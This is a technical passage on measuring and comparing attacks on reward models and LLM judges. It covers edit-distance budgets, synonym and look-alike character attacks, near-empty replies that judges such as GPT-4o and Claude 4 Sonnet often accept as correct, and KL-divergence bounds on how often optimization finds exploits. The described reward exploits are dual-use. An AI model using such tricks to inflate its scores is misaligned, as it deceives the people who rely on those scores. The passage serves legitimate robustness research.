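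$$d(S,S') = \begin{cases} |S| & \text{if } S' \text{ is empty} \\ |S'| & \text{if } S \text{ is empty} \\ d(S_{2:}, S'_{2:}) & \text{if } s_1 = s'_1 \\ 1 + \min\{d(S_{2:}, S'),\ d(S, S'_{2:}),\ d(S_{2:}, S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Matching first symbols cost nothing. Otherwise the formula takes the cheapest of a deletion, an insertion and a substitution, and counts one edit.

Edit distance depends on whether edits are counted in characters, words or tokens. Turning "summer" into "winter" takes four character edits but one word edit. A misspelling can be one character edit and several token edits, because tokenizers break unfamiliar strings into pieces. Edit distance in tokens therefore varies between reward models with different tokenizers, so a limit in characters or words is easier to compare across them.

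Unlike KL divergence, edit distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if two texts are each within 5 edits of an original, they are within 10 edits of each other. But it is a poor measure of reordering. Moving a 100-word paragraph to the end of a long answer can take 200 word edits, even if a reader would hardly care.

### Other limits in use

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort the limits that attackers accept into four groups, which require the edited text to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original, or not look tampered with. Edit distance belongs to the overlap group.

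A cap on inserted tokens limits how much the attacker can add while leaving the original text unchanged, as in the attacks on process reward models. With a similarity threshold, a second neural network turns the original and edited texts into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them must stay above some value, such as 0.7.

A fluency limit caps the text's perplexity under a language model. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a uniform choice among 20 tokens at every position. The near-nonsense string that Kwa and colleagues found has a perplexity above 20,000, so almost any limit would exclude it.

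The last option is a fixed list of rewrites that should preserve meaning or ranking. Because the list has no adjustable setting, it gives one point on a robustness curve, and the tester can't extend the curve by searching harder.

### The premise behind small edits

These limits come from work on image classifiers, where an attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice and the classifier's label changes. Nobody has to label the new image, since its true label can't have changed. By the same reasoning, a small edit to a text doesn't change its gold reward, so a large change in the reward model's proxy reward must be an error. If this holds, a tester needs no human judgments of the edited texts.

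A small edit sometimes preserves a text's meaning while changing a model's output. In an example from Morris and colleagues, adding one letter to "film" in a negative movie review changed a classifier's label to positive. But text has no equivalent of an invisible pixel change. Replacing "summer" with "winter" changes only one word, yet it reverses the meaning of Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. One wrong digit can ruin a proof, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word of a text without affecting its quality.

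Automatic checks on meaning have not reliably stopped attacks from changing what a text means. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), swaps words for synonyms until a classifier changes its label. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether its edits preserved meaning, the average answer was 3.28 on a five-point scale, where 4 means "agree". They then tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, and TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The 2019 paper had also reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an older attack based on a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues held both attacks to the same limits, the older one's search did better, so TextFooler's reported advantage had come from looser limits.

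*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four common ways of choosing replacement words. A large share of the replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning, and the usual checks were poor at catching them. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that TextFooler changes one word at a time, so the final text can be much less similar to the original than the threshold suggests. Comparing every version with the original text fixes this. KL divergence has the same problem when a training method keeps replacing the reference policy.

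For reward models, a weaker premise is often enough. An attacker who starts from a bad response gains if the score rises while the quality doesn't, so the tester only needs to know that the edit didn't make the response good. This is usually safe to assume if the response has many faults, but not if it has only one, such as a proof with a single wrong digit, because one edit could fix it.

### Guarantees within an edit distance

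The small-edit premise also underlies certificates, which are proofs that no edit within a given distance changes a classifier's answer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound how much one character edit can change the gap between two classes' scores. If one edit changes the gap by at most $G$ and the gap is $g$, the label cannot change under fewer than $g/G$ edits. On a news classification dataset, their small convolutional network provably kept the correct label under any single edit for 38.80% of texts, and under any two for 13.93%. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a different kind of guarantee, for a classifier smoothed with random noise, where the worst case is that all the allowed edits are substitutions.

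A certificate against small edits suits a news topic classifier, because changing one character almost never changes an article's topic. It can conflict with a reward model's purpose, though. Suppose a reward model scores a correct proof above a copy with one wrong digit, and a developer wants a guarantee that the correct proof will still score higher than the copy after any one-character edit to it. No reward model can meet that guarantee, because one of those edits turns the correct proof into the copy, and a text can't score higher than itself. More generally, if one edit changes the score by at most $G$, the two proofs' scores can't differ by more than $G$. Lowering $G$ makes the reward model harder to attack with small edits, but it also limits how much the model can penalize small mistakes.

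### How many texts a budget reaches

Take a response of $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The number of texts that differ from it by exactly $k$ substitutions is

$$\binom{L}{k}(V-1)^k$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the positions, and each position then has $V-1$ other tokens available. With 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000:

| Substitutions | Texts within reach | Natural log (nats) |
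|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 16.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 32.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 48.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10⁶⁶ | 152.8 |

Also allowing a single insertion would add about 20 million more texts, and allowing a single deletion would add at most 200. The nats in the last column are the log of a count, not a KL divergence from the reference policy, which gives these texts very unequal probabilities.

Scoring all 20 million one-substitution texts would take about 150 times the largest budget that Tamber and colleagues allowed per text. That is possible but takes a lot of compute, and it would show whether any single substitution works on that text. A full search over three substitutions would take $10^{16}$ times their budget, so a practical search can cover only some of the candidates, and its failure doesn't rule out a successful attack.

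An attacker may be able to exploit an edit budget that is too large to search in full. If the effects of separate substitutions added up exactly, the scores of the 20 million single substitutions would be enough to find the best combination of three. The effects don't add up exactly in real reward models, but a greedy search can succeed if they do so approximately.

The number of possible texts also depends on which edits the rules allow. If each of 150 words has ten acceptable synonyms, one swap gives 1,500 texts and three swaps give about 550 million. Single-character replacements are also few, but according to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, checking all of them can take tens of thousands of runs of the network.

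Short responses are easier still to search. Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-token reply to a question. They stopped at one token because the number of combinations grows quickly with length, and Llama 3's vocabulary gives about 16 billion two-token replies.

### Replies of a few tokens

After their training run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues collected ten nearly empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks, a single heading word in four languages, and two stock phrases that open a worked solution. They paired each response with questions and reference answers from five test sets, then asked language models to judge whether the response matched the reference answer, so every "yes" was an error.

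| Judge | Average error rate | Worst response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, 7B, also trained on truncated responses | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An attacker who picks one of the ten responses at random succeeds at the average rate. An attacker who can query the judge would try all ten and succeed at least as often as the best single response. On the MATH benchmark of high-school problems, a blank space alone got past Claude 4 Sonnet 57.7% of the time.

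This budget limits the length of the response, not the number of edits to an existing one. Most of these responses are one or two edits from an empty reply but about 200 edits from a real 200-token solution, since nearly all of the solution has to be deleted. An attack limited to ten token edits of a real solution could not produce them.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts was not a dependable defense. It cut the 72B Qwen model's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more on math. It cut the 72B model's average error rate from 87.6% to zero on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions.

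The most effective fix was training on similar failures. Master-RM's extra training data are 20,000 model-written solutions, each cut off after the first sentence and labeled wrong. None of the ten test responses was among them. The result is encouraging for this family of attacks but is weaker evidence about others, because all ten test responses lack an answer.

### Rewrites that should not change a ranking

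*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models by applying a fixed list of 28 rewrites to RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. Some rewrites use templates, such as wrapping a text in quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos or translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, math or safety prompts.

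Wu and colleagues usually apply the same rewrite to both responses and check only whether the reward model still prefers the better one, rather than assume that a rewrite leaves quality unchanged. If adding quotation marks makes a response slightly uglier, for example, both responses get uglier. This approach is sensible, and it works because reward models are meant for comparing responses.

The experiments covered seven reward models that output a score and three language models that pick a winner. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of the scoring models lost.

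| Rewrite | Skywork, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from each text | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Replace one letter in 30% of words | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Paraphrase with a language model | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| Swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets | 32 | 35 | 20 |

Deleting one word did little harm. Look-alike letters left the InternLM2 model at 53%, barely better than guessing. They can change almost every word, which puts the altered text far from the original by edit distance, but a person reading the screen would see almost no difference. This attack fits the standard borrowed from images better than any other in the table, yet any tight edit budget would rule it out.

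The paraphrase results need more caution because a language model wrote the paraphrases and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand. Some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrases that changed which response was better. Such changes can't explain the results for math, where swapping the answer formats of the correct and incorrect solutions cut the 8B Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. This suggests that the model had partly learned the format. The scoring model that ranked first on the original texts also lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reran the benchmark on reward models built from other base models and also reports large drops under minor edits.

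Robustness to rewrites may also help a little when somebody optimizes against the reward model. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On ordinary chat prompts, it lost 7.9 points of accuracy under the rewrites, compared with 15.3 for a standard model. They then used each reward model in two ways, for best-of-64 and for training on the selected responses. A language model judge preferred the results from the penalized model, with a win rate of at most 59%. Best-of-64 applies no more than 3.17 nats of KL divergence, so this is weak evidence about heavier training.

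### Edits that should change a ranking

A reward model could pass every test of this kind by ignoring details, so it also needs tests in which a small change makes the response worse. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides one called RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of a sound response and a flawed one, covering 13 patterns of flaw. For 784 pairs, on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the sound responses. A language model then rewrote each sound response to introduce one flaw while preserving its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

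Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did not always score higher, as the 20B model scored 79.9% and a 3B model 82.8%.

The averages hide large differences between patterns. One pattern reverses which side of a legal case bears the burden of proof. Six of the eight models preferred the sound response every time, and the other two did so 87% and 89% of the time. Another pattern removes hedges such as "likely" and "in most cases", making a qualified conclusion read as certain. On those pairs, the models preferred the sound response between 21% and 77% of the time. Both patterns should need only a few changed words, and on average they alter the length by less than 1%. The reward models' errors depended far more on what the edit did than on its size.

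RewardHackBench controls length, which is a much looser limit than edit distance. The difference in length between two texts is only a lower bound on the number of edits, so two unrelated 500-word essays would meet the limit. Matching lengths stops a reward model from scoring well by preferring longer or shorter responses, but the benchmark still doesn't test at a known edit distance.

Developers can also repair the listed patterns. Liu, Bo and colleagues removed the directions associated with each reward model's worst patterns from its final layer, which raised accuracy on those patterns by an average of 21.1 points. They did not train policies against the edited models, so it is unclear whether a search would find other flaws.

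### Why word substitution did poorly against reward models

Bukharin and colleagues found that TextFooler never succeeded against reward models by their strict criterion, although it should have done well if reward models are this sensitive to rewriting. They suggest that the attack was designed for weaker models and was not meant to work on pairs. The second explanation probably matters more.

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label while keeping the meaning. A reward model outputs scores instead of labels, so Bukharin and colleagues paired each altered text with the original. Even their loose criterion requires the gold reward to score the original higher. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and the better it preserves the meaning, the less likely it is to meet this criterion. If the synonyms preserve quality, the gold reward hardly changes, and which text scores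 higher is close to chance. The strict criterion requires a gold score far below average, which a faithful synonym swap of an ordinary response can't produce.

Results on three large public reward models fit this explanation. Human annotators counted 13% to 20% of TextFooler's attempts as successes. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge the rates were 27% to 56%, and with Llama 405B they were 1% or 2%. This spread suggests that the original and edited texts were often so close in quality that the verdict depended on the judge. The attack policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained, which had no original text to preserve, succeeded 79% to 100% of the time by human judgment. TextFooler's low success rate is therefore poor evidence that a reward model is robust to small edits, because it mostly reflects how rarely a synonym swap both raises the score and spoils the response.

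### Small edits and small KL divergence

Edit distance compares two texts, while KL divergence compares two distributions over texts, so a fluent paraphrase can be many edits away but close in KL divergence. Two responses drawn from the same reference policy may differ in almost every token, yet the KL divergence between their sources is zero. If the reference policy uses two phrasings equally often, a policy that always uses one of them is only 0.69 nats away, even if the phrasings share no words. An edit budget is also a poor guide to what training will find, because a policy can rewrite the whole response.

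Suppose a policy copies the reference policy's responses but always inserts one odd token, at a point where the reference policy would write it once in a billion times. That single edit adds 20.7 nats of KL divergence, before counting its effect on the probability of the text that follows. It has little effect on the perplexity of a whole response, raising it by about 11% over 200 tokens. Over a window of ten tokens, it multiplies the perplexity by about eight, so a fluency limit meant to catch small insertions should be applied to short stretches of text.

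## Converting a budget from one unit to another

Suppose one paper tests a reward model with best-of-64 sampling and another trains a policy against the same model for 200 steps. Comparing the results requires both budgets in one unit, usually KL divergence because it applies to any policy. A formula converts a sample count to KL divergence, but converting a step count requires measurements from the training run. Even at the same KL divergence, two attacks can expose very different defects in the reward model.

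### Samples to KL divergence

Best-of-n has a KL divergence of

$$K = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

if no two of the n draws ever share a score. Repeated or tied responses lower it, so in general the formula is an upper bound. It needs nothing except n, which makes this the strongest conversion available.

Converting K back to n requires solving the formula for n, and above about 3 nats, $n \approx e^{K+1}$ is accurate to within 2%. At small budgets, it matters that n must be a whole number. For example, best-of-13 has a KL divergence of 1.64 nats and best-of-14 has 1.71, so no best-of-n matches a budget between those values exactly.

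Any rule that returns one of n reference samples, including best-of-n, makes each response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model, so the KL divergence K is at most log n. This limit is slightly weaker than the one for best-of-n. For n = 64, it is 4.16 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-n.

### KL divergence to the chance of a rare exploit

A KL budget also limits how often a policy can write any particular kind of response. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy writes a response containing some exploit, and $q$ the probability that the optimized policy does. The data-processing inequality holds that discarding information can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Replacing each response with a yes-or-no label for the exploit discards information, so

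$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le K$$

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, get from here to a simple formula in one step. The left side equals $q\log\frac1p$, plus a term that is never negative, plus $q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)$, which is never below $-\log 2$. Dropping the middle term and rearranging gives

$$q \le \frac{K + \log 2}{\log(1/p)}$$

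This bound holds for every policy, reward model and attack method, but it is loose when K is small. At K = 0 the two policies are identical and $q$ must equal $p$, yet for $p = e^{-20}$ the formula allows $q$ to be as high as 3.5%. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (Issa, Esposito and Gastpar, 2019) gives a sharper bound, the largest $q$ that satisfies the two-outcome inequality. It has no closed form but is easy to compute numerically. The paper shows that no better bound in terms of K and $p$ is possible, because some pair of two-outcome distributions always reaches it. For a language model, the policy that reaches it writes the exploit more often and otherwise keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities.

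Now take an exploit that the reference policy writes with probability $e^{-20}$, or about once in 485 million responses. Suppose that training produces a policy that writes it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The exploit has become 48.5 million times as likely, which is a log-ratio of 17.70. Everything else has become 0.9 times as likely, a log-ratio of −0.105. The KL divergence is

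$$K = 0.1 \times 17.70 + 0.9 \times (-0.105) = 1.675 \text{ nats}$$

The simple formula allows an exploit rate of 11.8% at this K, so it is nearly tight here. The square-root bound is far looser, allowing 92% when the reward is 1 for the exploit and 0 for everything else.

Best-of-n reaches the same KL divergence, 1.675 nats, at n between 13 and 14. If the exploit outscores everything else, best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the samples. With 13 or 14 samples, the chance of that is 13 or 14 times $e^{-20}$, or about 3 in 100 million. The trained policy therefore writes the exploit more than 3 million times as often as best-of-n at the same KL divergence. To return the exploit 10% of the time, best-of-n would need 51 million samples per prompt, which is 16.75 nats by the formula.

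The table repeats the comparison at other budgets for the same exploit.

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest exploit rate any policy can reach | Best-of-n with about the same KL divergence | Chance that best-of-n returns the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 6 | 1 in 81 million |
| 1.675 | 10% | 13 or 14 | 1 in 36 million |
| 5 | 28% | 402 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10 | 53% | 60,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
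| 20 | 100% | 1.3 billion | 93% |

The gap arises because a huge probability ratio on a tenth of responses adds little KL divergence. Best-of-n can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n, so its KL divergence comes from mildly favoring the better ordinary responses.

The left half of the table shows what a KL budget permits, but training may not find it. The earlier estimate for Bukharin and colleagues' attacker was 61,440 training queries. At this exploit's starting frequency, a run of that size would have about a 1 in 7,900 chance of sampling it at least once. If the exploit raises the score only when it is complete, the run will almost certainly miss it.

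However, many exploits earn partial credit. Suppose this one consists of 20 successive unusual choices, each with probability $1/e$, and each raises the score a little. The first batch will contain plenty of responses with the first two or three choices. The update makes those common, so later batches get further along the sequence. Best-of-n can't accumulate progress, because it starts again from the reference policy on every prompt.

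### KL divergence to a number of samples

The n with the same KL divergence as K is different from the number of reference samples needed to reproduce a policy's behavior. A tester might want the second number to predict a trained policy's average gold reward from a large pool of scored reference responses. The standard method is importance sampling, which weights each reference response by its probability ratio, $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, and averages.

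Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this takes about $e^K$ samples, where K is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy. With $n = e^{K+t}$ samples, the average error is at most a constant times

$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} > K + \frac t2\right)}$$

where $y$ comes from the trained policy and the constant depends on the size of the rewards. With $n = e^{K-t}$ samples, the method can fail even to estimate the average of a reward that is always 1.

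The rule requires the log-ratio of a typical response to be close to its average, K, which is the condition expressed by the probability in the formula. This is plausible if a policy differs slightly from the reference policy at every token. Suppose each of 400 tokens independently adds 0.05 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The total then averages 20 nats, with a standard deviation of 6. Even in this case, "about $e^K$" is loose, because one standard deviation either way gives a range of $e^{14}$ to $e^{26}$ samples, or 1.2 million to about 200 billion.

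The policy that writes the exploit 10% of the time does not meet the condition at all. Its log-ratios are 17.70 and −0.105, neither of which is near the average of 1.675. Under the rule, $e^{1.675}$, or about 5 samples, would be enough. Those samples would almost certainly all be ordinary responses, each with a weight of 0.9. The estimate would leave out the exploit's contribution, and because the weights would be identical, the tester would see no sign that anything was missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging accuracy by the sample variance.

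Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the condition with an exact one. Importance sampling becomes accurate if and only if n grows much larger than the probability ratio of almost every response that the trained policy writes. For the exploit policy, n must be much larger than 48.5 million, about 9 million times the number given by the $e^K$ rule.

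An attacker usually wants to output a response rather than estimate an average. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) ask how many reference samples a procedure needs if it must return one of them and imitate a target policy to within ε, the largest allowed gap between the probabilities that the procedure and the target assign to any set of responses. If only the target's KL divergence $K$ is known, the procedure needs roughly $e^{K/\varepsilon}$ samples in the worst case.

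The exploit policy shows where the division by ε comes from. If a policy writes an exploit a fraction $f$ of the time and the exploit accounts for nearly all of K, then K is roughly $f$ times the exploit's log-ratio, so the ratio is roughly $e^{K/f}$. To reproduce the exploit, sampling must raise its probability by that factor. With K = 1.675 and $f = 0.1$, the estimate is 19 million, which is the same order of magnitude as the true ratio of 48.5 million.

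Chi-squared divergence gives a much better estimate of the number of samples than KL divergence does. Block and Polyanskiy show that about $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ samples are enough to imitate a policy to within $\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor. The exploit policy's chi-squared divergence is 4.85 million, so imitating it to within 0.05 should take around 97 million samples. A direct count gives 25 million, while the worst-case rule from KL divergence gives 350 trillion.

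The simplest conversion uses rejection sampling to turn M, the largest ratio of target to reference probability, into a number of samples. The procedure draws a response from the reference policy, accepts it with probability equal to its ratio divided by M, and draws again after a rejection. An accepted response follows the target policy's distribution exactly, and $M\log(1/\delta)$ draws are enough to accept at least one response with probability at least $1-\delta$.

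### When best-of-n matches the best policy at the same KL divergence

The worked example might seem to contradict a result from Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024). In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, they prove that best-of-n becomes equivalent to KL-constrained optimization, which finds the policy with the highest average reward within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. This optimal policy is always an exponential tilt of the reference policy. For responses of m tokens and a budget of δ nats per token, they set $n = e^{m\delta}$ and show that the KL divergence from best-of-n to the optimal policy, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

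The proof assumes that the language model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, and that the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each token. Yang and colleagues call these simplifying assumptions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes the first assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier tokens. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, so neither proof covers a reward model whose score jumps when one phrase appears.

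The limit is also far from practice. At 0.1 nats per token and 200 tokens, $n = e^{m\delta}$ is about 485 million samples. Because the theorem divides by response length, the total difference between the two policies can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the length.

Yang and colleagues also ran simulations with single draws from random distributions, where the theorem doesn't apply. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence from best-of-n to the optimal policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. They found the first result striking, and it is for typical outputs, but it is less informative about rare ones because this KL divergence averages over the outputs best-of-n returns. If the optimal policy wrote an exploit in almost 1% of responses, best-of-n never wrote it, and both gave all other outputs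 the same relative probabilities, the KL divergence would still be only 0.01 nats.

For a single output with a continuous range of scores, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that best-of-n matches the optimal policy exactly when the scores have a ceiling, $b$, and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution. The probability ratio for best-of-n is $n u^{n-1}$ for a response at percentile $u$. This equals $n e^{(n-1)\log u}$, so best-of-n is always an exponential tilt with $\log u$ as its reward, and is therefore the optimal policy for that reward. It is also optimal for the reward model's scores if they equal a constant plus a positive multiple of $\log u$.

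An exploit with a very high score is close to the opposite extreme from this case. Suppose the scores of ordinary responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the exploit from the worked example scores 50 above their mean. The optimal policy with a budget of 1.73 nats then produces the exploit 10% of the time. Best-of-14, at 1.71 nats, returns it 3 times in 100 million, because it uses only the order of the scores and not the size of the gap. If the exploit scores just 6 above the mean, barely more than the best ordinary response in 485 million, the optimal policy produces it about once in 39,000 responses, which is around 900 times as often as best-of-14.

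The results above concern the proxy reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how well best-of-n does on the true reward when the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses. The paper measures best-of-n against the best guarantee that any method could offer relative to a given comparison policy. How well best-of-n does by this standard depends on how the comparison policy's probability ratios are spread out.

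If the ratio of the comparison policy's probabilities to the base model's is at most M, best-of-n with n a little above M comes close to the comparison policy. Its shortfall in true reward is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{M}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. If only the average ratio under the comparison policy is bounded (equivalently, the chi-squared divergence is bounded), best-of-n can't match the comparison policy for any n. In the worst case, its shortfall shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible shortfall shrinks like $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, a reward error of 0.001 would then give a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

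The KL-constrained optimum doesn't always reach the yardstick either, and sampling from it can take far more work. With a KL penalty of β on rewards between 0 and R, some responses can become up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely, and rejection sampling needs about that many draws. For R/β = 20, that is 485 million. Huang and colleagues propose a chi-squared penalty instead, for which the largest ratio is only about R/β. The same β doesn't apply the same pressure under the two penalties, so these numbers only compare how many draws sampling takes.

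Their experiments suggest that the gap is often small when the true reward is simply right or wrong. The comparison policy is then the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the largest and average ratios are equal. On grade-school math, best-of-8,192 changed a small model's accuracy by −5.6%, +4.1%, +12.1% and +13.1% with four reward models of increasing size. Sampling with the chi-squared penalty, tuned for each reward model, gave +0.9%, +5.6%, +12.0% and +12.4%. All four best-of-n runs had the same n and the same KL ceiling of 8.0 nats. Converting between budget units could not have predicted the drop in accuracy with the smallest reward model, because the drop depends on that model's errors.

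### Training steps and queries to KL divergence

No formula can compute the KL divergence from the number of training steps and the run's settings alone, because it also depends on the reward model. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything barely changes the policy, so two runs with identical settings but different reward models can end at very different KL divergences.

The researcher can measure the conversion from the training run, though. They save the policy at several points and estimate K for each saved copy from a few hundred sampled responses, using the same prompts each time.

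Suppose the log gives 0.35 nats at step 50, 1.2 at step 100 and 4.4 at step 200. The mix of steady drift and random noise described earlier predicts a curve of the form

$$K(t) = at + bt^2$$

and these numbers fit it with $a = 0.002$ and $b = 0.0001$. A result reported at step 150 can then go on a KL axis at 2.55 nats. Extrapolating is riskier. The curve predicts 16.8 nats at step 400, but if the run has a KL penalty, K may have leveled off long before that. Reading values between logged points is safe enough, and beyond the last one the researcher should measure again.

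The number of sampled responses matters because log-ratios vary widely. For the policy that writes the $e^{-20}$ exploit 10% of the time, their standard deviation is 5.3 nats, so an estimate of K from 400 responses has a standard error of 0.27 nats. That is large relative to K's value of 1.675 nats.

A calibration also belongs to one reward model, so someone who trains against two reward models needs a log for each.

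A query count converts to a bound on KL divergence if every response the attacker scores is a fresh draw from the reference policy and the attacker returns one of them. Q queries on a prompt then give a KL divergence of at most log Q, which is 6.2 nats for 480 queries.

The limit no longer applies once an attacker trains a policy, and using more queries can then lower K. In the run above, noise contributed 0.2 of the 1.2 nats at step 100. Doubling the number of responses per prompt doubles the queries and roughly halves that contribution, so K at step 100 falls to about 1.1 nats.

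A search that rewrites one text has no limit of this kind either. Its KL divergence depends on the final text, and the same 131,072 queries could end at a fluent sentence or at near-nonsense like Kwa and colleagues' string. If the attacker always returns the final text, the KL divergence on that prompt is minus the log of the text's probability under the reference policy.

### Edits to KL divergence

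For an edited text, the useful quantity is the log of how much less likely the edit made it. Let $y$ be the original, $y'$ the edited version, and $s$ the first token where they differ. Everything before $s$ cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')} = \sum_{t \ge s}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_{t \ge s}\log \pi_0(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})$$

This formula does not include the size of the edit. The result depends partly on how surprising the new tokens are in their places. Swapping a word for a synonym half as likely gives 0.69 nats, and inserting a token that the reference policy would write there once in 485 million times gives 20 nats. Correcting a typo can make a text 50,000 times as likely, which gives −10.8 nats.

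An edit also changes the probability of the text after it, since a language model conditions each token on everything before it. If inserting "not" early in an answer lowers the log-probability of each of the next 30 tokens by 0.1 nats, because they go on to argue the opposite, the answer's log-probability falls by 3 nats in addition to the change from the word itself.

The log-ratio above is for one text, so the attack has to define a policy before it has a KL divergence. Suppose the attacker samples a response from the reference policy and applies a fixed editing rule, such as always inserting a certain phrase after the first word. If the rule never turns two different responses into the same text, the attacker's policy produces the edited text $y'$ with the same probability as the reference policy produces the original response $y$. Its KL divergence is then the average of the log-ratio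 over the reference policy's responses.

If the rule merges responses, the true KL divergence is higher than this average. Correcting typos can merge responses, because the reference policy may also write the corrected text without help. If 5% of the copies of every response contain a typo, correcting them makes each clean text 1/0.95 times as likely, which gives a KL divergence of 0.05 nats. The average log-ratio would be negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

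If the exploit in the worked example is a single inserted token, an attacker who edits text by hand needs one edit, while an attacker who relies on sampling needs hundreds of millions of draws.

### The conversions together

In the table, $p$ is the reference policy's probability of writing an exploit, and "measured" means someone has to compute log-probabilities for that particular attack.

| From | To | Formula | Assumption | Status |
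|---|---|---|---|---|
| n, best-of-n | KL divergence | $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ | No tied or repeated responses | Exact; upper bound otherwise |
| n, any selection rule | KL divergence | $\log n$ | Returns one of n reference draws | Upper bound |
| KL divergence | n for best-of-n with the same K | $e^{K+1}$ | No tied or repeated responses, K above 3 nats | Within 2% |
| n, best-of-n | Chance of an exploit | $1-(1-p)^n$ | Exploit outscores everything else | Exact; upper bound otherwise |
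| KL divergence | Chance of an exploit | $\frac{K+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}$ | None | Upper bound |
| Largest ratio M | Samples that reproduce a policy | $M\log(1/\delta)$ | M is finite; failure chance δ | Sufficient |
| Chi-squared | Samples that imitate a policy to within ε | $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ | Finite chi-squared divergence | Sufficient, up to a log factor |
| KL divergence | Samples that reproduce a policy's averages | $e^K$ | Log-ratios stay close to K | Rough order of magnitude |
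| KL divergence | Samples that imitate a policy to within ε | $e^{K/\varepsilon}$ | None | Worst case, roughly |
| δ nats per token | n at which best-of-n matches the optimal policy | $e^{m\delta}$ | Additive reward, limited memory, very long responses | Limit, per token |
| Training steps t | KL divergence | $at + bt^2$ | Fitted to the same run, before any plateau | Measured |
| Q queries, training or text search | KL divergence | None | | Measured |
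| Edits by a fixed rule | KL divergence | Average of $\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y')}$ | The rule never merges two responses | Measured; lower bound if it merges |

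## Reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared at the same KL divergence

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can be plotted on the same graph when both budgets are measured in nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attacked the same reward models with both methods and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. The two curves differed, and this difference is the main evidence on whether KL divergence can serve as a common unit of attack effort.

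### The experiment

All the models came from the GPT-3 family. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project supplied the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two smaller ones did little better than guessing, so the researchers left them out.

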